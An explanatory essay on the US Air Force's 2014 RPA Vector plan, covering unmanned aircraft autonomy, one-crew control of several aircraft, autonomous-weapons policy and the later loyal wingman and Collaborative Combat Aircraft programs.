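# The US Air Force's "RPA Vector" of 2014: Its Vision of Autonomous, Teamed and Swarming Aircraft

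## What the RPA Vector is and which plans it followed

The U.S. Air Force's *RPA Vector* (2014) is a plan of about 100 pages for developing the service's unmanned aircraft from 2013 to 2038. RPA stands for remotely piloted aircraft, the Air Force's name for its larger unmanned aircraft, and a vector, in aviation, is a heading to steer. Air Force headquarters dated the document 17 February 2014 and released it on 4 April. Much of it concerns practical matters such as satellite links, sensors, engines and purchasing rules. The *RPA Vector* also argues for more autonomy, which is the ability of an aircraft's software to carry out tasks without continuous human input. It describes three main uses for autonomy: one crew controlling several aircraft, unmanned aircraft that accompany manned ones, and swarms.

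### The fleet in 2014

The Defense Department sorts unmanned aircraft into five groups by weight, operating altitude and speed, from hand-launched models in Group 1 to the largest in Group 5. The Air Force calls Groups 4 and 5 RPA. A rated pilot (a fully qualified military aviator) flies them from a ground control station while a second crew member operates the sensors. The Air Force calls Groups 1 to 3 small unmanned aircraft systems, or SUAS. Breaking Defense's *Drones Are Growing on the Air Force* (2015) gives their upper weight limit as 1,320 pounds. Their operators do not have to be rated pilots, and some of the aircraft, such as the RQ-11 Raven, fit in a backpack.

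Among its remotely piloted aircraft, the Air Force relied mainly on the MQ-1 Predator and its larger successor, the MQ-9 Reaper. Both are slow, propeller-driven aircraft that can watch the ground for many hours and fire missiles at targets. The Air Force measured their output in combat air patrols, each of which keeps an aircraft over its area around the clock. It planned to provide 65 patrols by May 2014, about 33 with Predators and 32 with Reapers, and then to move to Reapers alone. The RQ-4 Global Hawk, a high-flying reconnaissance aircraft, sustained three more patrols worldwide. The whole remotely piloted fleet had just under 400 aircraft.

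The number of RPA patrols had grown very fast, from five in 2004 to 33 in 2008, according to *Consolidating the Revolution* (Deptula, 2017), a briefing by the retired general who had been the Air Force's first deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. The RPA Vector puts personnel at 2,100 in 2005 and an expected 9,900 in 2017, counting mechanics and intelligence staff as well as aircrew. In fiscal year 2012 more aircrew went through initial training for RPA than for fighters or for bombers.

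The word "unmanned" is therefore slightly misleading. Deptula puts one Predator or Reaper patrol at about 200 people: 54 to run the mission, 61 to launch, land and maintain the aircraft, and 95 to turn the sensor data into usable intelligence. Only 14 of them are pilots, so autonomy that relieves only the pilots saves little manpower. The planners of 2014 seem to have recognized this, because they wanted the first work on autonomy to go into processing sensor data on board the aircraft, so that analysts had less to sift through.

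An arrangement called remote split operations lets many of these people work far from the fighting. One crew, at an airfield near the battlefield, launches and lands the aircraft. After takeoff, another crew takes over by satellite link and flies the mission, often from the United States. The forward base then needs fewer people and less supply and protection, and commanders can shift effort between regions without moving the mission crews.

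The drawback of remote operation is that it depends on the link between pilot and aircraft. Signals arrive late, and the Air Force Research Laboratory was working on a display that would compensate by showing the pilot a forecast of the aircraft's attitude. The network behind the link had also grown in haste. The RPA Vector says that the Air Force had neither optimized the network nor fully worked out its future design, and that the service paid for it from war funds and general operating money because it had no permanent budget line.

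### Contested airspace and less money

RPA operations had grown up mostly in places where nobody could shoot the aircraft down. The planners named Baghdad and Libya as exceptions, but conceded that the usefulness of RPA across the full range of military operations "remains mostly untested". National strategy was then turning toward Asia and the Pacific, where an enemy might attack the aircraft or jam their links. The U.S. Air Force calls such conditions "anti-access/area denial"; a plainer term is "contested airspace". Jamming is a particular threat to remote split operations, because the pilot cannot control a Reaper without its satellite link.

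The next generation of RPA would have to detect, avoid or counter threats while staying over a target area for a long time. The planners listed possible means, including speed, stealth, altitude, countermeasures and expendable aircraft, but did not choose between them. They judged existing stealth technology good enough for the threats of the day, but loitering for hours in a heavily defended area would need stealth that nobody had yet developed. They hoped for a first operational capability around 2030.

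Money was short as well. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Aperture* (2014) reports that in a March 2014 speech the chief of staff, General Mark Welsh, called the service's existing plan for the mid-2020s and beyond "a pipe dream" and said "we can't afford it". The Air Force expected to be the smallest in its history by 2020. Much of the unmanned fleet had arrived through special additions by Congress, outside the normal purchasing process, and war funding kept it going. Urgent purchases had also left the service with more than 20 configurations of the Reaper, which the planners called "logistically unsupportable" in the long term.

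### What kind of document it is

After an introduction and a survey of current operations, the longest parts of the RPA Vector set out a vision for the future force and the "enabling concepts", or supporting technologies, that it would need. A final section deals with procurement. The vision itself has four parts:

- Manned and remotely piloted aircraft work together in every kind of operation, in safe and in dangerous airspace.
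- Adaptable autonomous systems come into wide use, to save time and gain an advantage over adversaries.
- Systems become more interoperable, through open designs, common standards and interchangeable parts.
- The Air Force teams with other departments, allies, universities and industry on research. ("Teaming" here means organizations; elsewhere in the document it mostly means aircraft.)

The RPA Vector rests on eight assumptions, some of them important to its argument. One is that more autonomy will increase capability in both safe and hostile environments while cutting operating costs. The planners thus assume something close to what a sceptic would want them to demonstrate. Eggers (2013), a technology chief at Air Force headquarters, had briefed a conference on the draft in June 2013. The briefing, *A Future Vision for Remotely Piloted Aircraft*, spoke of research that promised "enormous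 efficiencies", but its slides give no figures for the savings.

The RPA Vector also assumes that secure and robust command links will be essential for success in all environments. Yet a main military reason for autonomy is that an enemy may cut those links. The planners wanted both links that are harder to detect and jam, and aircraft that can continue a mission by themselves when the links fail. Each costs money, and the RPA Vector does not specify how to divide a budget between them.

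The RPA Vector is a reference for the people who write the Air Force's master plans and its formal requirements for new equipment. The Air Force divides its work into "core functions", such as air superiority and airlift, and each has a master plan that connects strategy with spending. The RPA Vector itself funds nothing and does not formally rank its priorities. The closest it comes to a ranking is an assumption that whatever directly supports the National Defense Strategy will come first, which in practice excludes very little. Programs that already had money appear beside ideas that had none, so an idea's inclusion is weak evidence that anyone meant to buy it. A last assumption reads, in full, "Impacts of budget sequestration can be mitigated". Sequestration was the set of automatic federal spending cuts then in force.

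### The plans before it

Few of the ideas about autonomy were new in 2014. The *Strategic Vision* (U.S. Air Force, 2005), recommended in a report on a 2004 war game, covered the next 20 to 25 years. It treated autonomy primarily as a way to relieve people of dull work. Many tasks in aviation consist of watching readings that rarely change, and computers do this better than people. Operators freed from these tasks might each manage several aircraft, though the *Strategic Vision* warned that many of the necessary technologies did not yet exist.

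Beyond dull work, the 2005 text envisions armed RPA flying in strike groups with manned aircraft or hunting in pairs deep in enemy territory, and suitably programmed aircraft continuing their missions while cut off from the network. It proposes loading instructions in advance so that an aircraft that lost its link could circle and continue its task, try to reconnect and, after a set time, fly home. Concern about links predates the turn toward Asia. When the Air Force released the vision, a General Clarke warned that the communications and intelligence systems behind the aircraft were "vulnerable to attack", according to *Air Force Releases UAV Strategic Vision* (2006).

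The U.S. Air Force's next plan was the *USAF Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009 to 2047*, which the RPA Vector later replaced. Generals presented it on 23 July 2009 as a template for the Air Force of 2047, the service's hundredth year, according to Shephard Media's *Unmanned aircraft take on increased importance*. It describes a family of "increasingly automated" aircraft, from insect-like machines to ones the size of tankers. Its planners called it "actionable", and its recommendations range from doctrine to buildings. They include two new squadrons for small aircraft by 2010, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Roadmap for Robotics*.

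The 2009 plan was also bolder about dates. A timeline from it, which Deptula reproduces, has four phases running from fiscal year 2009 to 2047. It includes multi-aircraft control, the loyal wingman (an unmanned aircraft that accompanies a manned one) and swarming, as well as automatic engagement of targets and an "autonomous fight". The RPA Vector's three uses of autonomy therefore all come from the 2009 plan.

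The RPA Vector mainly changed the reasoning around them. It looked 25 years ahead instead of 38, and its planners had to reconcile the aims of 2009 with "the reality of constrained resources". They also justified autonomy in more military terms than the planners of 2005 had. They wrote that some decisions in combat come many orders of magnitude faster than a human can react, and that sensors collect more data than people can review. They were cautious about weapons, and said that legal and ethical questions came before any autonomous attack.

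The other services and the Defense Department had their own plans. The Department could use its roadmaps to set targets for the services. In the 2002 edition, it asked them to bring the accident rate of larger unmanned aircraft below 20 per 100,000 flight hours by fiscal year 2009. The Predator had averaged about 24 from 1999 to 2004, according to the U.S. Air Force's 2005 vision. Later editions are titled Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap. The RPA Vector quotes the one for fiscal years 2011–2036 on the lack of routine access to American civil airspace, which kept crews from training freely. The edition for 2013–2038 covers the same years as the RPA Vector, and another followed for 2017–2042.

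The RPA Vector cites the Army's roadmap for 2010–2035, but the Army's aircraft, like those of the Navy and Marines, mostly flew within direct radio range of a local control station. The Air Force depended far more on satellites, so it had more to fix if its aircraft were to fight through jamming.

### Release and reception

The Air Force published the RPA Vector in April 2014, later than it had expected. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *RPA Vector Report Coming*, a spokeswoman had promised the report for the fall, evidently of 2013. Officials presented it largely as a message to industry. The official account, *Future outlook released for remotely piloted aircraft* (Leslie, 2014), describes it as a guide to the capabilities the service wanted from private companies, and also dwells on using the aircraft to help after earthquakes and wildfires.

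Colonel Kenneth Callahan, who directed the Air Force's RPA capabilities office, compared the state of RPA to that of the airplane in World War I. The technology was largely in hand, he said, and the task was to work out "what to do with it", as Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted him. He added that people paid too much attention to the aircraft and too little to the networks that made them useful. The planners of 2005 had made a similar comparison, likening the arming of the Predator to the mounting of guns on biplanes. If the comparison was apt both times, the Air Force's thinking about how to use the aircraft was still at an early stage after some two million combat hours.

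Trade reporters concentrated on the range of missions. Defense One's *Air Force* (2014) reported that unmanned aircraft would take over work traditionally done by manned ones, from air superiority to medical evacuation, with nuclear strike the likely exception. This slightly overstates the plan. The planners committed the service to consider manned, unmanned and mixed options each time it bought a new aircraft beyond existing programs, but did not promise to choose the unmanned one.

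The Washington Times (2014) called the document a "wish list of sorts" without price tags. That seems fair, since the planners wrote of looking past "austere fiscal realities" to what technology might allow. Callahan told the paper that the service could not buy "every shiny object". Deptula objected in the paper that the number of patrols mattered less to troops than the information they received. Dan Goure of the Lexington Institute, a think tank, asked whether anyone could design a combat drone for a high-threat environment. The Washington Times (2014) also reported that Callahan said in June he expected new work to focus less on counterinsurgency and more on contested environments such as those of Russia and China.

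### The promised review

The U.S. Air Force committed to reviewing and updating the RPA Vector within two years, "as required". In 2016 it published a plan for only part of the fleet, the *Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems (SUAS) Flight Plan*, which runs to 2036. The plan responded to a familiar fear, cited in Defense One's *Air force turns its attention to small UAS platforms* (2016), that a technologically stronger enemy could nullify the Predator and Reaper. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Future of Drones*, Lieutenant General Robert Otto, then the head of Air Force intelligence, called small aircraft the future "cornerstone" of the service's reconnaissance. Their attractions were lower cost and more autonomy. The new plan also took up one request from the 2014 planners, who had complained that small aircraft lacked advocates at headquarters.

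It is unclear whether anyone carried out the wider review. The Air Force does not appear to have published a second RPA Vector. In June 2017, Deptula used the four points from 2014 to summarize the service's vision for its remotely piloted aircraft.

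## One crew for several aircraft, and who decides to use weapons

The Air Force adopted the term "remotely piloted aircraft" because people thought "unmanned" meant that the machines ran themselves, according to the Mitchell Institute (2017). In 2014 each Predator or Reaper normally had its own pilot and sensor operator, even on the long flight to its target. The RPA Vector gives four reasons for handing more of this work to software: some decisions come too fast for people, sensors collect more than people can watch, crews cost money, and an enemy may jam the links to the aircraft. These reasons vary in strength and support different kinds of autonomy.

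### The case for autonomy

"RPA Vector" uses the modern fighter as an example of a computer acting faster than a person can. The aircraft is aerodynamically unstable, and no pilot could correct its motion quickly enough, so a computer does that while the pilot decides where to go. The U.S. Air Force wanted to extend this division of labor, and expected that within 25 years software would supply critical information "orders of magnitude faster than humans".

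The flight-control example is sound but narrow. Flight-control software deals with aerodynamics, which engineers can measure in a wind tunnel, and its sensors show within a fraction of a second whether a correction worked. Software that judges whether a truck carries missiles has neither advantage, and the enemy will try to fool it. Acting faster also leaves a person without the time they might need to notice a mistake. The argument is therefore strong for letting software dodge a missile, but much weaker for letting it choose what to attack.

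The argument from data is more modest. People are bad at watching hours of video in case something happens, so the planners wanted software to search what the sensors collected and nominate possible targets, while people interpreted the results and made the decisions. But an analyst who sees only what the software picks out cannot notice what it missed, and may come to approve its nominations without much thought. How much these problems matter depends on the software's error rates, for which the planners proposed no limit.

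In discussing cost, a 2009 U.S. Air Force briefing had compared aircraft with cargo cranes. A conventional harbor needs four operators per crane, while an automated one needs one operator for six cranes, which the briefing counted as a 24-fold gain. The arithmetic is right, but a harbor is easier to automate than combat, where targets hide and enemies jam signals. The war in Ukraine does confirm that crews are a burden. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the crew for a typical strike by one small drone at three to six people.

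The argument about jamming has held up best. RPA Vector noted that autonomy lets an aircraft continue its mission after losing contact and also lowers the demands on the link. A narrow satellite channel or shortwave radio cannot carry video, but it might carry basic commands to an aircraft that handles the rest. Twelve years later, CSIS still describes dependence on a continuous link as the critical weakness of unmanned systems, most of which crash or drift off course without one. According to CSIS, nobody has fielded a drone that can do the whole job alone, although Russia's V2U comes closest.

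After the link fails, the software acts alone and nobody can correct it. Much more can go wrong if the aircraft continues an attack than if it finishes photographing a runway.

All four arguments also assume that the software works, which is hard to establish. Nobody can test an autonomous aircraft in every combination of weather, damage, jamming and deception that it might meet. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that commanders and operators did not trust autonomous functions to work as intended in all situations. The RPA Vector quotes the board's advice that designers think about the person and the machine together, rather than treat autonomy as a property of the vehicle.

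In *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), the office of the Air Force's chief scientist described a further problem with automation. The more reliable it is, the less its supervisors notice and the less able they are to take over when it fails. This is a problem for any plan that relies on a person as the safeguard. Testing methods were still unsettled in June 2026, when the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave defense and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI systems.

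### Multi-aircraft control

In multi-aircraft control, one pilot or crew supervises several unmanned aircraft at once. The planners compared the pilot to the leader of a four-aircraft formation, who directs the other three without flying them.

For the near term, "RPA Vector" set strict conditions for one crew to control several aircraft. The aircraft needed a high level of autonomy, the mission could have "no lethal effects", and the environment had to be permissive, meaning that no enemy could seriously threaten the aircraft. The targets had to be immobile, and the mission could not depend on watching people or activities associated with them.

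These conditions rule out most of what made the Predator and Reaper valuable. One crew could use several aircraft to photograph a row of bridges, but could not follow a car or watch a house to learn who visited it. The conditions also rule out contested airspace, one of the main reasons for wanting autonomy. They make sense if the crew's attention is the scarce resource, because a crew that spends five minutes on another aircraft can still photograph a bridge afterward but may have lost a car.

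Transit fits the conditions well. To watch one place continuously, the Air Force must launch a replacement before the first aircraft leaves, and mission crews could spend several hours on each journey. The planners proposed a dedicated workstation from which one crew would monitor several aircraft flying to and from their targets.

To illustrate the savings with invented figures, suppose a 24-hour sortie includes four hours of travel each way, leaving 16 hours over the target. Continuous cover then takes one and a half sorties a day, or 36 crew-hours, 12 of them in transit. If one crew handles four aircraft in transit, those 12 hours fall to three and the total falls to 27, a saving of a quarter.

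However, the transit crew must have four aircraft to handle. Each patrol has on average only half an aircraft in transit, so about eight patrols would have to share the crew. With four patrols, each needs 30 crew-hours in total. With two, each needs 36 again, because a transit crew on duty all day uses as many crew-hours as it replaces. Schedulers would also have to spread out departures so that the crew didn't have too many aircraft at one time and hardly any at another.

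The saving also depends on how far the aircraft must travel. The 2009 briefing assumed 50 patrols with seven more aircraft constantly in transit, so only about one aircraft in eight was traveling, compared with one in three in the example. Two transit crews could handle all seven, which would reduce the crews on duty from 57 to 52, or by 9 percent. Even the larger saving of a quarter would free only three or four of the 14 pilots among a patrol's 200 or so people, plus some sensor operators.

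### How many aircraft can one person supervise?

Researchers call this number the "fan-out". Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a way to estimate it for robots in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003). Their method needs two quantities. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator must then spend on it before turning to something else. In the notation of later papers:

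fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

If an aircraft can fly for 12 minutes unattended and then needs three minutes of the pilot's time, the fan-out is 12 ÷ 3 + 1, or five. During those 12 minutes, the pilot can spend three minutes on each of four other aircraft.

This is an upper limit, since it assumes that the aircraft need help one at a time and at convenient moments. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell corrected it in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008) by adding waiting time to the interaction time. An aircraft may wait because the pilot is busy with another, must first work out what this one was doing, or has not noticed that it needs help. If the waits total three minutes, the fan-out in the example drops to 12 ÷ 6 + 1, or three.

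Cummings and Mitchell applied the correction to an experiment in which people supervised four simulated aircraft. Including the waits lowered the predicted capacity by up to 67 percent, and the largest cause was operators losing track of the situation. Better automation shortens the waits without keeping the pilot alert. Even with highly automated aircraft that needed people only for exceptions, capacity was 36 percent lower than the uncorrected formula predicted.

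The formula also helps explain the planners' conditions. Neglect time is long when an aircraft is in transit, but close to zero when the crew is guiding a missile. The fan-out during missile guidance is therefore about one, no matter how good the workstation is.

### What the aircraft would have to do alone

Lengthening the neglect time requires the aircraft to handle more of its own problems. RPA Vector grouped the necessary technologies under the name CAMARO, for "cooperative automated multi-aircraft RPA operations". It said CAMARO might eventually serve loyal wingmen and swarms as well as multi-aircraft control, but needed more autonomy than any aircraft then had.

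An aircraft with CAMARO would diagnose its own faults. If it lost its link, or the crew switched the link off to avoid detection, it would work through the same checklist as a pilot. A sense-and-avoid system would keep it clear of other aircraft, partly by transmitting its position and intentions to them. Otherwise it would communicate "by exception", sending and receiving short bursts of data at set times so that an enemy had less to detect or jam.

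These requirements conflict. An aircraft that broadcasts its position to avoid collisions also helps an enemy find it, so crews would presumably have to choose between safety in shared airspace and concealment. The planners also wanted the aircraft to diagnose itself and report serious faults so that the pilot could decide whether to bring it home, but they did not explain who would decide if a fault occurred while the link was down. Under the Air Force's 2005 vision, an aircraft that is cut off eventually flies home. This predictability helps air traffic controllers, but the aircraft abandons its mission whenever the jamming lasts long enough.

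Two smaller projects dealt with what the crew would see and do. The Multi-aircraft Manager was a prototype display that showed supervisors each aircraft's location and assigned task, and the planners hoped to develop it into a tool for managing transit. FLEX-IT, short for Flexible Levels of Execution—Interface Technologies, was to give crews a library of automated behaviors that they could start singly or combine into larger tasks. This would let a crew hand over much of the work in quiet periods and take it back when something happened. Its developers were to begin with single aircraft and study coordination between several only "as resources permit".

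### Trials with the Predator and Reaper

The Air Force had already tested multi-aircraft control in flight. DefenceTalk's *Predators Fly First Four-Ship Sorties* describes an early trial over southern Nevada in which testers flew two Predators together on two days and four on the next two days, to see whether one pilot could control them all. Tests were under way at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada when the 2009 plan came out, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Persistence-Plus Cockpit*. One pilot could therefore control four aircraft well before 2014, though doing useful work with all four was harder.

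The best-documented recent test is from December 2023. A single crew from Air Force Special Operations Command used a new control suite to fly three Reapers at the same time at Cannon Air Force Base and a nearby range in New Mexico, Airforce Technology reported. In a separate demonstration, a Reaper launched a smaller drone in flight. The crew controlling the three Reapers did only basic tasks. They took control of each aircraft, moved the area in which it circled, and had it climb and descend, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Nearly ten years after the RPA Vector, the test was still within the document's near-term conditions. It showed that the controls worked, but gives little idea of how a crew would cope if two aircraft needed help at once.

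Automatic takeoff and landing may reduce staffing more than having one crew control several aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine also reported that student crews in New Mexico used such software to launch, fly and land two Reapers in North Dakota entirely by satellite. This removes the need for a separate launch crew at the airfield, and each aircraft can still have its own crew's full attention during the mission.

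### Who decides to use weapons

"RPA Vector" said that technology could one day let machines select and attack targets independently, but that the Air Force and the Defense Department "must first address the legal, moral, and ethical concerns" and consider minimum safeguards. It said that nuclear strike by unmanned aircraft would probably not be technically feasible without new safeguards, and that the Air Force might reject it even with them. It called for the ethical debate to take place soon, so that policy would guide the technology.

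The Department of Defense already had a policy on autonomous weapons, although the planners did not cite it in their passage on lethal autonomy. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), known as Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a person has selected. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The exemptions include some defenses against incoming missiles.

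An armed Reaper is semi-autonomous by this definition, and would remain so if its pilot supervised three others, provided that a person selected every target. The directive thus places no direct limit on how many aircraft one pilot may control. Under the 2012 text, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned aircraft must not choose new targets when communications fail, though it may still engage one that an authorized operator has already selected.

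People often describe the policy as requiring a "human in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the directive neither contains the phrase nor bans autonomous weapons. The confusion extends to the Pentagon, where an official told NOTUS in June 2026, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That may be how the forces operate, but the directive does not require it. It calls for "appropriate" human judgment, which can mean approving each shot or deciding in advance where and when a weapon may find and attack targets by itself.

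The revised version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), kept this approach. Michael Horowitz, who led the revision, called it "not a major policy change" and said that it prohibited no particular weapon, Breaking Defense (2023) reported. An addition that matters for remotely piloted aircraft exempts operator-supervised weapons from senior review if they defend unmanned vehicles by attacking equipment, not people. An unmanned aircraft could thus shoot down a missile by itself under an operator's supervision, a case in which the argument from speed is strongest.

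Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision an inadequate response to ethical, legal, accountability and security concerns. Accountability is perhaps the hardest of these. The official quoted by NOTUS placed responsibility on the operator and the chain of command, not the software. That settles who must answer for an attack, but it is strange to hold them responsible if the software chose the target while out of contact and nobody could have predicted the choice. The usual reply, made by some American defense leaders, is that the country may have to build such weapons if its competitors do (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

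On 5 June 2026, the White House memorandum ordered another update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, followed by annual reviews. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also requires the AI systems that the forces adopt to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. An aircraft that chooses its own targets after losing its link would seem to fail that test. The update was still pending in July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* urged the Department to tighten its terms, and it is unclear whether a new text has been issued.

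In a June letter objecting to the pace, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from firing on American troops, and whether 90 days allowed enough analysis. He also warned that an adversary might manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause accidents, because allies might then restrict American use of their bases and airspace.

Congress has also taken up the question. On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved provisions that emphasize human judgment and responsibility but also urge the Department to "maximize uses" of the technology (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The House committee's bill would extend the directive to mission planning (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*). CSIS similarly wants the definition of an autonomous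 weapon to cover software that selects targets and commands other weapons. Such rules could apply to the RPA Vector's target-nominating software, which its planners had treated as one of the least troubling uses of autonomy.

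## The loyal wingman: unmanned aircraft that accompany manned ones

The autonomy that would let one ground crew supervise several Reapers could also let a fighter pilot direct drones from the cockpit. The U.S. Air Force called such a drone a "loyal wingman," meaning an unmanned aircraft that accompanies a manned one and works with it on the same mission. In an ordinary formation, the wingman is the pilot who flies near the leader, protects them and follows their directions.

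One manned aircraft would control one or more loyal wingmen, but the planners wrote that controlling "does not necessarily imply flight control". It could mean only assigning tasks. A pilot might tell a drone to search a valley for radars, and the drone would work out its own route and stay clear of other aircraft. The NATO standard that the planners cited has five levels of control, from receiving a drone's data indirectly to launching and landing it. These levels specify which functions a person controls but not how detailed the person's orders have to be, and that detail matters more to someone who is also flying a fighter.

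Unlike loyal wingmen, aircraft in a swarm coordinate with each other while people supervise the group, and no manned aircraft needs to accompany them. The two ideas can overlap, since two loyal wingmen that divide a search between themselves behave like a very small swarm, even though they have a leader.

### Roles and requirements

The planners envisioned a loyal wingman that could do reconnaissance, attack supply routes and air defenses, fight enemy aircraft, direct a group of micro-drones, jam radars, or serve as a decoy. As a weapons "mule", it would carry extra missiles for the manned aircraft to use. This would help stealth fighters, which have to carry their weapons inside the fuselage to stay hard to detect. An F-22 has room for only eight air-to-air missiles there.

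The unmanned wingman would need to defend itself and communicate over links that are hard for an enemy to detect. Its performance would have to "closely match" that of the manned aircraft. The planners suggested formations of up to four aircraft, in which the wingmen might report their position, condition and emergencies to the leader by sound or on a display. The planners also wanted any unmanned aircraft that attacks air defenses to have high subsonic speed, a range of 1,000 nautical miles, decoys, missile warning and jammers.

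A loyal wingman that can keep up with a fighter and survive the same missiles will cost a large fraction of the fighter's price, so a commander will be less willing to lose it. The planners wanted an affordable force but set no price for the loyal wingman, so they never had to choose between performance and the number of aircraft.

### Hard cases for the definition

The planners' own example of a cargo convoy, in which a large unmanned transport follows a manned one, is a borderline case because it involves no combat. It still fits the definition, because the drone accompanies a manned aircraft and shares its mission, and matching the leader's performance is much easier when both fly straight and level. Whether an unmanned tanker qualifies depends on how it is used. It is a loyal wingman if it travels with a formation, but not if it circles at a fixed point and refuels whichever aircraft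 arrive.

An optionally piloted aircraft can fly with a crew on board or by remote control, so it keeps a cockpit and life support, which add weight and cost. The U.S. Air Force liked the flexibility because a commander could leave the cockpit empty on a dangerous mission, or put a pilot in it if enemy action or a policy restriction ruled out remote control. "Loyal wingman" describes an aircraft's role on a particular flight rather than its design, so an optionally piloted aircraft could fly as a loyal wingman on one mission and with a pilot on the next.

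A loyal wingman does not have to stay close to its leader all the time. Air Force planners expected mixed formations to split up and land at different places, and they wanted unmanned aircraft to go ahead of manned ones against air defenses. However, a drone sent off alone on its own mission would no longer be a loyal wingman.

Drones that take orders from the ground are the hardest to classify, because RPA Vector describes the loyal wingman in two ways. Its basic definition requires only that the drone accompany a manned aircraft and work with it, which a drone flown by a pilot in Nevada could do. Elsewhere it says that the manned aircraft controls the drone. The second description is more useful because it separates the loyal wingman from manned–unmanned teaming in general. A Reaper whose ground crew cooperates with a fighter is an example of teaming, but it is not a loyal wingman in this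 second sense because the fighter pilot cannot give it tasks directly.

### The timetable

The planners expected loyal wingmen to "fully integrate" with manned and remotely piloted aircraft over the next 15 to 20 years, or between about 2029 and 2034. They wanted the next-generation RPA, a successor to the Predator that could work alone or in a team, in service around 2030. The wingman date is harder to meet, because an aircraft can enter service years before pilots know how to fight alongside it.

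The Air Force's current program, Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), aims to field its first aircraft toward the end of the decade, close to the early end of the 2014 document's date range for loyal wingmen. The program did not necessarily come out of that document. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025) calls the aircraft a "so-called 'loyal wingman'" but traces the technology to a decade of projects by the Air Force, its research laboratory and the defense research agency DARPA. The idea was also older than 2014.

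Work on a successor to the Reaper is further behind. The Air Force now wants 500 new drones for that job too, as Trevithick reported in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (2026).

### From Skyborg to two production aircraft

The Air Force Research Laboratory's Skyborg program, which became public in 2019, developed autonomy software that could run on different makes of inexpensive aircraft. The software first flew in April 2021, on a small jet drone made by Kratos. Kratos also made the XQ-58 Valkyrie, a larger jet that first flew in 2019 and uses rockets to help it take off from a rail instead of a runway. In 2024, two Air Force F-35s flew with a Marine Corps Valkyrie in a test from Eglin Air Force Base in Florida (Trevithick and Altman, 2026, *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*).

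With CCA, the Air Force turned such experiments into a purchasing program. It gave initial contracts to Anduril, Boeing, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman in January 2024, and in April it chose Anduril and General Atomics to build test aircraft. Anduril had acquired its design, the Fury, by buying a small North Carolina company in 2023. General Atomics based its design on the experimental XQ-67A, which emphasizes endurance over speed and maneuverability, according to the Congressional Research Service. By then, the idea that a wingman must closely match its leader had evidently become somewhat less influential.

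On 17 June 2026 the Air Force awarded General Atomics and Anduril production contracts for Increment 1, the first batch. *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (Scanlon, 2026) reported that these were the first CCAs cleared for production. The General Atomics aircraft is the FQ-42A and Anduril's is the FQ-44A; a leading Y, as in YFQ-42A, marks a prototype. In September the Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, named them Vengeance and Fury, respectively (Stassis, 2026, *Vengeance and Fury*). A week later the Air Force received a new Vengeance at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada (Singsit, 2026, *USAF receives FQ-42 Vengeance as CCA programme advances*).

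### Buying the software separately

In the June awards, the Air Force bought mission autonomy software separately from the aircraft. Edwards Air Force Base (2026) describes a "competitive marketplace" of six software vendors. In February the program had validated an open architecture, a set of common interfaces meant to let the Air Force add technology from any vendor. GovConWire says the separate awards "broke procurement molds" and should make the software easier to update.

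This stems from a complaint in the RPA Vector that the Air Force did not own the data rights for the Predator, Reaper or Global Hawk in 2014, so it depended on the manufacturers to modify the aircraft. If another company can supply the software, an aircraft maker has less power over the price of upgrades, and the Air Force can replace poor software without replacing the aircraft.

Running different vendors' software on different aircraft requires more testing. If all six vendors' software flew on both aircraft, the Air Force would have 12 combinations to check. Common interfaces let the parts exchange data, but a program written for one aircraft may still fly another poorly. Pilots would also have to learn how each program behaves, much as they do with a human wingman.

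### What the aircraft have done in flight

By September 2026 the Vengeance was flying in formation with crewed fighters, but *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that real teaming trials were still ahead. Flying near a fighter shows that the drone can hold its position safely, which is necessary but far short of taking orders in combat.

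Then, in October, an F-22 pilot controlled a Fury from the cockpit for the first time. Trevithick (2026), in *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit*, calls this a key milestone because F-22s will be the first fighters to direct CCAs. Singsit (2026), in *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*, describes it as "airborne tactical control". The test paired one manned aircraft with one drone, which is the basic form of the 2014 concept.

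In a November test of coordination between the drones, Shield AI's autonomy software, Hivemind, flew CCAs in formation and carried out tactics for fighting enemy aircraft beyond visual range, as Stassis reported in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (2026). Such fights are probably among the easier kinds of air combat to automate, because the aircraft mostly rely on radar tracks and missile ranges, which software handles well, and nobody has to recognize anything by eye. Automation is harder when the enemy jams the radar or behaves in ways the programmers did not expect.

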